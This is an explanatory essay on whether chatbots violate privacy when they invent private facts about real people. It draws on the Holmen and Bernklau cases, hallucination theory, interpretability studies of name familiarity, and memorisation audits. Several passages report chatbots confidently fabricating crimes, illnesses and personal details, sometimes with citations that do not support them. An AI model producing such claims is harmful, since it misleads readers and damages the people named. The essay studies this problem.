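# Whether AI systems can violate privacy by inventing private facts about real people

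## What it means for a chatbot to invent a private fact

Chatbots sometimes attribute an illness, a debt, an affair or a criminal record to a real person when no source supports the claim. Few people doubt that this can hurt the person, but it is much less clear what kind of wrong it is, or whether it can invade the person's privacy, since a false claim seems to reveal nothing about them.

In a widely reported case from August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who holds no public position, asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. The digital rights group noyb (2025) reproduced the answer in a complaint on his behalf. According to ChatGPT, two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near the family home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. The answer ended with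 a remark that the incident had highlighted "issues of mental health" and the complexity of family life.

None of this happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he has three children, all sons, and the age gap in the story is close to the real one. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), he said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

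Nobody has established where the true details came from. Holmen ran several searches that day, including one on his brother's name, and noyb conceded in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that these could have influenced the answer. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting his name with a murder, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. noyb has published a screenshot but not the whole conversation, and The Decoder's staff could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The details may have come from text about the family in ChatGPT's training data, from something Holmen had typed earlier, or from chance (Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, though three sons would be harder to guess). The answer disclosed real information about a private family alongside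 the fabrication if the details came from training data, but not if they were right by chance.

It also matters who read the answer. As far as anyone has reported, Holmen was its only reader until he went public. In its complaint, still pending in late 2026, noyb mostly described harm that would follow if the story reached his neighbours.

### How a language model writes about a named person

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". An untrained model's guesses are close to random. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that the continuations found in an enormous amount of text become more probable. Developers then train it further to answer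 questions helpfully.

When a user asks about a person, the software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one with some randomness, and the whole procedure repeats on the slightly longer text. If q is the question and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the tokens of the answer, then the probability of the whole answer is

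P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

The probability of each word depends on the words before it. Once the answer to Holmen's question contained the words "tragic event", a death, a shocked community and a trial all became more likely to follow. A sentence of 21 years, which the answer gave as Norway's maximum, fits a Norwegian double murder whoever the defendant is. No step in this process looks up a record of the person or checks that one exists.

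Because a chatbot's output is partly random, the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a popular chatbot for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and the search results become part of the text that the model continues. According to noyb, the murder story stopped appearing after OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. But chatbots that search can still invent facts. James Keene, an American author, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that appear with search results. He alleges that one cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim (Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)).

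### Memorised, inferred, invented

A private fact is a claim, true or false, about a matter that people may normally keep to themselves, such as their health, sex life or finances. "She has epilepsy" is a private fact in this sense even if she doesn't have it.

A model can arrive at a private fact by memorisation, inference or invention. In memorisation, the model retains a specific item from its training data and can reproduce it. Although OpenAI stresses that its models contain weights and no copies of the training text, it removes duplicate material from that text "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", which would be pointless if weights could never reproduce an item. In inference, the model derives a claim about a person from other information about them, such as their name, job or writing. In invention, which some writers call confabulation, the model produces a claim about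 a particular person that rests on no record of that person.

Invention is one kind of hallucination, a term that writers define differently. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements from a language model, which excludes guesses that happen to be right. In the company's own example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday answers "September 10", with a one in 365 chance of being right. An invented diagnosis of a common illness is far more likely to be right, but even then the model had no basis for it. For questions of privacy, it is therefore more useful to define a hallucination as a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), does not count repeating incorrect training data as hallucination, on the ground that the model has generated nothing new. In either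 case, repeating a false record is not invention, because the claim comes from an existing record of the person.

Real outputs don't always fit one category. Microsoft's Copilot garbled articles by Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, and presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had only written about. Holmen's nationality could be an inference from his name, and the town could be a memory or a guess, but the murder conviction looks like pure invention.

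Privacy scholars distinguish a privacy loss from a privacy violation. A privacy loss occurs when other people learn or gain access to something private. It need not wrong anyone. For example, a patient who tells a friend about her illness loses some privacy and may be glad to do so. A privacy violation is a loss that wrongs the person or, on some views, a different act that wrongs them in the same way.

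### Why accusations of crime are poor test cases

Like Holmen's, most of the well-known incidents concern crime or misconduct. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) lists several. ChatGPT's output described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. It also accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of an embezzlement that never took place, and the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment. More recently, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac claimed in a lawsuit, which he ended in August 2026, that a Google summary had falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child online (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026).

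These cases are serious, but they do not help much in deciding whether inventing a fact violates privacy. Courts usually convict people in public and newspapers report it, so a true statement that a man is in prison for murder would often not be private. If the true statement would not invade his privacy, it is hard to see how the false one could. A false accusation of murder also damages his reputation so badly that defamation, the legal wrong of harming someone's reputation with a false statement, seems to account for the whole complaint. Any privacy wrong would therefore be hard to identify.

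Claims about health, sexuality and money help separate privacy from reputation, because they would be private if true and many carry no disgrace. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a woman's colleagues that she is having fertility treatment or has just inherited a large sum. Neither claim gives a decent person reason to think less of her. She may still object strongly to her colleagues discussing it, and if her objection is a good one, damage to her reputation doesn't explain it.

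Cases of this kind are less prominent in the public record. In one California lawsuit that comes close, a woman alleges that a man who was stalking her used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as psychologically defective, and then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). By her account, though, the man used the model for his own campaign, which is different from a chatbot volunteering a diagnosis in reply to an ordinary question. The Holmen answer also closed with a remark about mental health, but it attracted little attention next to the invented double murder.

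### Five cases about Dana

In a made-up example, Dana, a private individual, has applied for a job. Her prospective employer asks a chatbot whether she has any health problems. The chatbot answers that she has bipolar disorder, and the employer believes it. The five cases below keep the wording of this answer the same and vary only its origin and its truth, one at a time.

- Case A, a true memory. Dana has bipolar disorder. A clinic's patient list leaked onto the web and ended up in the training data, and the model reproduces her entry.
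- Case B, a true inference. Dana has bipolar disorder, and no text that the model has seen mentions it. The model derives the diagnosis from her public posts about sleepless weeks, a change of medication and a long absence from work.
- Case C, a false invention. Dana does not have bipolar disorder. The model has no information about her health and produces a diagnosis because a diagnosis is a plausible way to continue the text.
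- Case D, a true invention. The model again has no information about her health and produces the diagnosis in the same way, but Dana happens to have the illness.
- Case E, a false record. Dana does not have bipolar disorder. The clinic had mixed up two patients, its list leaked with the mistake in it, and the model reproduces her entry faithfully.

The employer cannot tell which case it is, and Dana may lose the job in any of them.

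### Three possible answers

One answer is that inventing a private fact about someone is a privacy wrong in its own right. Binns and Edwards lean this way when they write that outputs about real people can cause both reputational and privacy harms, especially when they are sensitive and false. The philosopher Le Morvan's *Privacy, Secrecy, Fact, and Falsehood* (2015) supplies a concept that would fit, propositional privacy, which covers personal falsehoods as well as personal facts. This answer works well for the leaked but mistaken record in case E, because it implies that Dana's privacy suffered just as it did in case A. Case C is harder to explain. In case A, something about Dana got out and could in principle be taken down, whereas in case C there was nothing to get out. Anyone who calls that a loss of privacy has to explain why idle gossip, or a novelist who happens to give a sick character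 Dana's full name, doesn't take away her privacy too.

Another answer is that inventing a private fact is wrong because it is defamatory or inaccurate, not because it violates privacy. noyb based the Holmen complaint on inaccuracy. This answer fits with factive privacy, the view that only true information about a person can reduce that person's privacy. *The Epistemic Account of Privacy* (Blaauw 2013) defines privacy this way, in terms of how other people are related to truths that one wants to keep private. Case C is then easy, because the chatbot spread a falsehood about Dana and revealed nothing. Case D is harder. The diagnosis is true, so Dana can't complain of inaccuracy and can hardly complain of defamation. Either she has no complaint at all, although her employer now believes exactly what she was hiding, or her complaint is about privacy. But if she has a privacy complaint in case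 D and not in case C, then whether the chatbot invaded her privacy depends on luck, since the model did the same thing both times. Philosophers who accept the factive view disagree about whether a lucky true belief is enough for a loss of privacy. Case E is also difficult. Dana would presumably be angry that her clinic file had got out, and it seems odd to tell her that the only thing wrong was the clerical error in it.

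The remaining answer is that invention violates privacy only under certain conditions. For Jansen, whether a hallucinated statement counts as personal data under European law depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A similar condition for privacy would be that the reader takes the claim as fact. This would excuse the novelist, but it would also make the wrong to Dana depend on how credulous her employer is. Another possible condition is that the claim came from a record of Dana or from some improper way of finding things out about her. Under this condition, the leaked records in cases A and E both count as violations, whether or not they are true, and the false invention in case C does not. Case B is disputable because every post the model drew on was public. Case D is an even harder case for this condition. It doesn't count as a violation, since no record leaked and nobody pried,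 yet Dana's employer ends up with the same true belief as in case A.

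## Why language models invent details about real people

In case C, the model has no information about Dana's health but names an illness when it could have answered "I don't know." Part of the cause is statistical and affects any model that learns by imitating text. The rest comes from how models process names, which words appear near a name in the training text, and how users phrase their questions.

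### Facts that follow no pattern

Language models rarely misspell common words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess a particular person's. In the technical paper behind OpenAI's article on hallucination, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang call such details arbitrary facts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to imitate text will get some arbitrary facts wrong even if the text contains no mistakes.

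Their main example is again Kalai's own birthday. In the paper's version of the test, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. The correct date is in autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year, and two named the wrong university.

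The proof starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Anyone can use a language model as a true-or-false classifier by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. If nothing in the training text separates a person's real birthday from the 364 other dates, this classifier will make many mistakes. The model's rate of false statements is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate.

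The four researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will be asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training text. Suppose a biologist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. Having so many species represented by a single butterfly suggests that she hasn't yet caught many of the others, and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people whose birthday never appeared.

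The resulting lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the share of the model's responses that are false.
- N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N.
- m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. If questions differ in this respect, m is the smallest such number.
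- δ measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as likely with the share of the training distribution that those statements make up. Training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. Each question must have a single correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and can be written in only one way. The training text must be free of errors, and users must ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. The bound also applies only to base models, which have gone through the first stage of training but have not yet learned to act as helpful assistants.

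Suppose there are 10,000 people. The training text gives the birthdays of 2,000 of them exactly once, gives those of another 2,000 four times each, and never gives those of the remaining 6,000. It therefore contains 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,000 birthday statements, and the singleton rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%. This rate is an estimate of the share of new questions that will concern the 6,000, so about one in five should. For these people, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected error rate is close to 20%. The errors do not necessarily concern the 2,000 people whose birthdays appear once, since the model may have memorised those birthdays.

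The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 8,000 people all had birthdays that appeared four times, there would be 34,000 statements and the rate would drop to about 6%, even though the same 2,000 people would still appear only once. The formula also gives no useful guarantee for a text this small, because with N = 10,000 its third term is about 0.90, far above the singleton rate of 0.20. With a billion birthday statements and the same 20% rate, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is also about 0.005, so at least 19% minus δ of the responses would be false.

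Simulations support the main relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. They also reduced it by deliberately miscalibrating a model. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, halved hallucination in some cases. The theory is still developing, though. *Innovation* (2026) re-examines an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala and notes that one version becomes uninformative once the training text is large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it. Avoiding this problem requires a further assumption about how probable the individual statements are.

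The bound's implications for private facts are less clear. Some illnesses are more common than others, and their rates vary with age and sex, so they are not arbitrary in the strict sense. A yes-or-no question, such as whether Dana has diabetes, has only one wrong answer, so the second term is 2 and the bound is trivial. Most importantly, the bound applies to an average over questions weighted by how often they come up in the training text, and hardly any text discusses the health of private individuals. A model could therefore have a very low average error rate and still invent an illness every time somebody asks about Dana. The reasoning about missing information still applies. Dana's name does not determine her medical history, and a base model that imitates confident biographical writing will fill the gap with a plausible answer.

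OpenAI's paper points out that a model that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and respond "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't rule out such a model because it would be badly calibrated as an imitator of text. Developers train chatbots to decline when they lack information, but the training works imperfectly, partly because most benchmarks give no credit for declining.

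### When a name looks familiar

To decline to answer at the right times, a chatbot needs an internal signal that distinguishes people it has information about from people it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested what the models could recall about each. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

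The researchers then examined the models with sparse autoencoders, tools that split the numbers inside a model into many components, only a few of which are active at any time. One component was active almost exclusively on known names, such as LeBron James. Another was active on unknown names, including the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

To test whether these components affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while the model was running. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the smallest model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that component from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model supply details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in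 a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The components seem to work by changing how much later parts of the model use the name. Some of these parts normally retrieve attributes, such as a player's team, from the name's position in the text. They attended to the name less when the unknown-name component was strong.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default because a group of components that leads to a "can't answer" response is active for any question. Recognising a well-known name suppresses this group. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" components, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

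According to Anthropic, recognising a name can also switch off the model's default refusal without any interference, even when the model has no other information about the person. The model then produces a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined to name a paper. Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

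These findings suggest that half-familiar names carry a particular risk. If a name is completely unfamiliar, the default refusal should stay in place, and if the person is very famous, the model has plenty of text to draw on. But a town councillor might appear only in a few dozen news reports about planning disputes. The model may recognise her name strongly enough to suppress the refusal while having no information about her health. If someone then asks which illness kept her away from a meeting, the familiar name makes the model more likely to answer, but not more likely to answer correctly. This example extrapolates from the experiments, which used questions about sports and papers. Separate privacy training could also lead the model to refuse a question about illness.

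Later work confirms that a model can recognise a person's name and still be unreliable about that person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, found an internal signal for familiarity that carried over between athletes, writers, musicians and cities. The signal could pick out unfamiliar names, but it could not show whether a model's statements about a familiar one were true. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, often invented details about familiar people, while larger models, with up to 11 billion, did so much less often.

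The same study tested Google's Gemma 4 12B on athletes, asking each question five times. The model declined all five times for 28 of 42 obscure real athletes and 24 of 42 made-up ones, but for only 7 of 42 well-known ones. Obscure athletes thus got about as much protection as made-up ones, and the model still answered at least once for a third of them. By contrast, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which did not test questions about people, found that models declined more often when an item was fabricated than when it was real but obscure. This would be expected if a little familiarity is enough to weaken the default refusal.

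### The reporter and his defendants

A model can also attach the wrong material to a familiar name. In August 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau looked himself up in Copilot to see what it would say about the articles on his culture blog, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. The answers described him as a man charged with child abuse who had confessed in court, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an unethical mortician who exploited grieving women. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, add that the answers also included his home address and telephone number, and a comment that it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family".

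Bernklau had reported on these crimes as a court journalist. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) traces the error to the statistical link between his byline and the accounts of abuse and fraud it had appeared beside for years. A model learns which words tend to occur together, and in most texts that mention a man, a charge and a courtroom, the man is the defendant. The convention that a byline names the writer is a weak signal by comparison. Since Copilot could search the web, it may have made the mistake while summarising his articles and not during training.

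The crimes in the answer were real, but other people had committed them. This makes the error more predictable than the one about Holmen, where nobody has found a link between the man and a murder. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* warned that lawyers and judges could suffer the same confusion. The risk plausibly extends to private facts that have nothing to do with crime. An oncologist's name appears in many texts about cancer, and an insolvency lawyer's in many texts about debt. The claim that Bernklau had stayed in a psychiatric hospital was already of this kind, although it drew less attention than the claim of child abuse.

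Magnussen and Böhme cite research showing that models can merge facts about different entities with the same or similar names. A diagnosis that one Dana has discussed in public could then end up in an answer about another. The claim would have a real source, but it wouldn't be based on any record of the second Dana, and she would find it just as hard to explain to her employer. Magnussen and Böhme also say that when people use language models to remove private information from a text, the models sometimes replace it with plausible fabrications.

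### Questions that assume an answer

When a user's question takes something for granted, that assumption becomes part of the text the model has to continue. "What was Dana treated for in 2019?" assumes that Dana was treated for something, so it leaves less room for a no than "Does Dana have any health problems?" does. In ordinary writing, the answer to a question asking what someone was treated for usually names a condition, so a model trained on such writing gives the names of conditions a higher probability. Questions about why someone left their spouse or how someone ran up their debts have the same effect.

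*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) reports an extreme example in which Falcon-7B, a small and fairly old model, was given the statement that Barack Obama won Miss Teen USA in 1997. The model repeated the statement and added that he was a high school student at the time. When the statement was attributed to *MIT Technology Review*, the model gave his age as 12 and added that the magazine had confirmed the information. Current chatbots would be very unlikely to accept this claim because their training data includes a great deal of text about Obama that contradicts it, but there is usually no such text about a private person.

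*PhantomBench* (2026) measured the effect of wording on a larger scale, using concepts that do not exist. Models invented an answer in 33.4% of cases when the question asked what a concept meant, which presumes that it exists, and in 16.2% when the question asked whether it existed. Many models correctly rejected a concept in one wording and explained it in another, which shows that they often fail to use information they have. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases overall and Llama 3.1 8B in 7.3%, but models that declined more often to answer about nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones. The test did not include people, but a made-up concept resembles an illness that someone never had, because in both cases the model has nothing to retrieve.

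Follow-up questions can lead a model to invent more details. Suppose the chatbot has told Dana's employer that she has bipolar disorder, and the employer asks how long she has had it and whether she takes medication. The diagnosis is now part of the conversation, so the most likely reply treats it as true and adds a date and a drug. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues tested models in conversations with several rounds of questions and found that hallucinations became more frequent in later rounds because models built on their earlier errors. The employer may find a detailed medical history more credible than a diagnosis alone, even though every detail depends on the same first guess.

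### How often models get people wrong

The best-known figures on how often language models invent details about people come from PersonQA, an OpenAI test that pairs questions about people with publicly available facts (alby13, 2025, *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests*). In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and the smaller o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1 (Techzine, *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*). The increase attracted a lot of attention because people expected newer models to be more accurate. But OpenAI designed the test to elicit hallucinations (passage quoted in Willison, *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*), so the rates don't measure how often users got false answers in everyday use, and the models are now old.

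OpenAI's next generation made far fewer errors on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on many subjects, mainly because it declined to answer more often. OpenAI reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test about entities of many kinds, shows the same pattern in two small models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each suitably described 38.8% of the entities, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30%, compared with almost 59% for Gemma. This is encouraging for private facts, because a model can become much safer for people like Dana without learning more about them.

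Web search reduces errors too. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA with search, which is close to the maximum possible because the test contains mistakes. They therefore built a harder test from questions on law, research, medicine and coding. The best configuration, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of the claims the researchers could check, compared with about 60% without search. Outside coding, a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, so the 60% figure may include true claims with bad references.

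None of these questions were about people's lives, and the rates can't be compared directly with PersonQA's, which count answers rather than individual claims. Still, with search on, models often cited a real and suitable source for details it did not contain. James Keene's allegation against Google follows the same pattern. An employer who sees a claim about Dana's health next to a link to her professional profile may not click the link.

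Outsiders have little information about how often the newest models hallucinate. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the technical document OpenAI released with the model in 2026, includes an internal hallucination test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", and not even the number of questions (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). A low error rate on such a test could reflect better models, easier questions or more frequent refusals.

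A bigger problem is that these tests mostly ask about public figures and public facts. To mark an answer as wrong, researchers need to know the right one, and they can't ethically compile a list of private citizens' diagnoses and debts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), for instance, includes questions about real scientists, but it draws on their Wikipedia and Wikidata profiles and deliberately excludes private personal data. The paper acknowledges that this favours scientists with richer public records in English. Such a test therefore doesn't measure how often models invent private details such as a miscarriage or bankruptcy.

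It is hard to tell whether published rates overstate or understate how often models invent details about private people. Models may invent less than the rates suggest because they decline more often when a name is unfamiliar and because developers train them to be careful with sensitive subjects. They may invent more about people with half-familiar names, because there is little text about those people to correct a wrong guess. Researchers have barely studied the question. Magnussen and Böhme reviewed several widely cited surveys of privacy in language models and found that none mentioned the accuracy of personal data, since the surveys concentrated on leaks and attacks. They also searched incident databases and legal complaints for cases of false personal data. They found very few, and the databases had filed them under misinformation instead of privacy.

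## Telling memorised facts from guesses and inventions

When the chatbot tells Dana's employer that she has bipolar disorder, the employer doesn't know whether the claim is true or where it came from. Dana can settle whether it is true. If she has the illness, she is in case A, B or D, and if she doesn't, she is in case C or E. Narrowing it down further means working out whether the model reproduced a record, derived the diagnosis from other information or made it up.

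Researchers have several tests that can help distinguish memorised facts from guesses and inventions. Most were meant to measure leaks of training data, and none can identify the source of a claim on its own.

### Looking for the record

The most direct test for memorisation requires a copy of the training text. Researchers pick an item in it, such as a phone number, give the model the words that came just before the item, and check whether the model continues with exactly that item. They usually take the most probable token at every step, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

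Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. They wrote software to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) in that text, then checked a sample by hand, which gave them 483 genuine items. They prompted six models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses, 14% of the IP addresses and under 5% of the phone numbers.

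Exact reproduction is a strict standard, since a phone number with one wrong digit counts as a failure. The researchers therefore also measured how close each answer came:

score = 1 − d/L

Here L is the length of the true item and d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's answer into it. A ten-digit number with one wrong digit scores 0.9. The largest model still averaged 0.34 when given only ten tokens of preceding text. This average is hard to interpret because any two Gmail addresses share their last ten characters.

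Exact matches have the same problem, because a match is evidence of memorisation only if the model could not easily have produced the item in some other way. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that it often could. They tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, and measured how much of each item already appeared in the prompt. Their largest model reproduced about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the prompt averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues excluded items with a large overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

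In another test, the models were given only a person's name and asked for the email address. About 80% of the correct answers were addresses at large public providers, mainly Gmail, and typically combined the person's first name and surname. A model can guess such an address without having seen it, and the models did get some addresses right that were not in their training text.

These results don't show that models never memorise personal information. The models in the study are fairly small, and their rates were far below Pythia's to begin with. But Subramani and colleagues' 13.6% may include items the model completed from clues in the prompt, and a diagnosis is much easier to complete this way than a phone number. Suppose a tester has the leaked patient list from case A and prompts the model with the start of Dana's entry. If the list comes from a psychiatric clinic, every entry ends in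 one of a few dozen diagnoses, and bipolar disorder is a common one. The result would be stronger evidence of memorisation if the model gave a different diagnosis when the tester replaced Dana's name with someone else's and left the rest of the entry unchanged.

Even a convincing match could not distinguish case A from case E, because a model can reproduce a mistaken record as easily as a correct one. A failed test does not rule out memorisation either, since a different prompt might have produced a match.

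Searching the training text avoids some of these problems. If it contains nothing about Dana's health, the model can't have memorised her diagnosis, although a search can miss a misspelt name or a post about "my sister". But most developers of modern models keep their training text private, which is one reason Subramani and colleagues used Pythia. For closed models, researchers have tried to detect whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Luo and colleagues tried eight such methods on texts containing email addresses. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores mostly fell between 0.50 and 0.60.

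### Asking again, and asking about nobody

When the training text isn't available, the simplest test is to repeat the question and compare the answers. A chatbot gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which was a good sign that it was guessing. If Dana's employer asked 20 times and got bipolar disorder, migraine, asthma and no illness at all, the employer would have little reason to believe any of these answers.

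Getting the same answer every time is much weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because models have default answers. One way to find these defaults is to ask about people who don't exist. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) did this in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, as part of an audit with LMP2, a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. They tested eight models on 50 personal features, from eye colour to medical conditions, for 100 famous people and 100 invented names made by recombining real first names and surnames.

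Companies don't usually let outsiders see the probability a model assigns to a chosen sentence, so the audit used sentences with an unfinished last word. To test where Harry Potter lives, for example, the tool would prompt the model to complete "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". For each feature, it used up to five wordings. It combined each wording with the first two letters of the true answer and with 20 random pairs of letters, and checked which answers kept coming back. It also ran sentences about "this person" instead of a named one, to discount answers the model would give about anybody. The tool then produced a confidence score, which is high when the answers concentrate on one value.

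In most of the models, confidence was clearly higher for famous people than for made-up ones, so the method does pick up something about particular names. But the models were often confident without any basis. Many repeatedly completed handedness with "ambidextrous" and phone numbers with "+1". Only Ministral 8B's confidence fell to nearly zero for made-up names. Even for famous people, models did badly on some features, including medical conditions and net worth. Often fewer than 20% of the answers were right, although confidence was moderate, at 0.45 to 0.70. A chatbot could therefore repeatedly name the same illness for Dana without any information about her.

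Asking the chatbot about made-up names would help here. If it also attributes bipolar disorder to most of 40 invented women of Dana's age and occupation, its answer about her is probably a default. If it attributes the disorder only to Dana, her name must affect the answer, but that may be because another Dana has written about having the illness, or because the name suggests a nationality or generation.

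### What accuracy shows

Another approach is to ask a language model whether each of many real people has some trait, and count the correct answers. The count means little without the base rate, which is the share of people who have the trait. Suppose 60 out of 100 people wear glasses. A program that answers "yes" about everyone is right 60% of the time, though it contains no information about any of them. If a language model also scores 60%, this is no evidence that it contains information about these individuals.

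Looking at wearers and non-wearers separately is more informative. The program answers "yes" for 100% of both groups. A model that answers "yes" for 36 of the 60 wearers and 16 of the 40 non-wearers would be right about 36 wearers and 24 non-wearers, so its overall accuracy would also be 60%. But it would answer "yes" for 60% of wearers and only 40% of non-wearers, so its answers would carry some information about who wears glasses.

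For a fact with thousands of possible values, 60% accuracy would be far above chance. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) put the chance of guessing someone's full date of birth at less than one in 35,000. In their audit, at least 83% of the birth dates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced for famous people were right. Chance can't explain this, so the models must have learned the dates from their training text.

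The audit's results for ordinary people look very different. Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 EU residents, who each chose three features, entered the true values and saw what GPT-4o produced for their name. The model's first answer was right 45% of the time. On 11 of the 50 features, it was right for at least 60% of the people who had chosen them:

| Feature | Correct first answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
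| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 43 of 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 31 of 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 18 of 29 | 62% |
| Place of education | 6 of 10 | 60% |

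Some of these figures rest on very few people, and many of the features are easy to guess. When asked how many people someone had killed, the models usually answered zero. A first name normally indicates sex, and a full name often indicates language and citizenship. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28% for those who thought it didn't. The 84% for sexual orientation may also reflect guessing, since a program that answered "heterosexual" for everyone would be right about most people.

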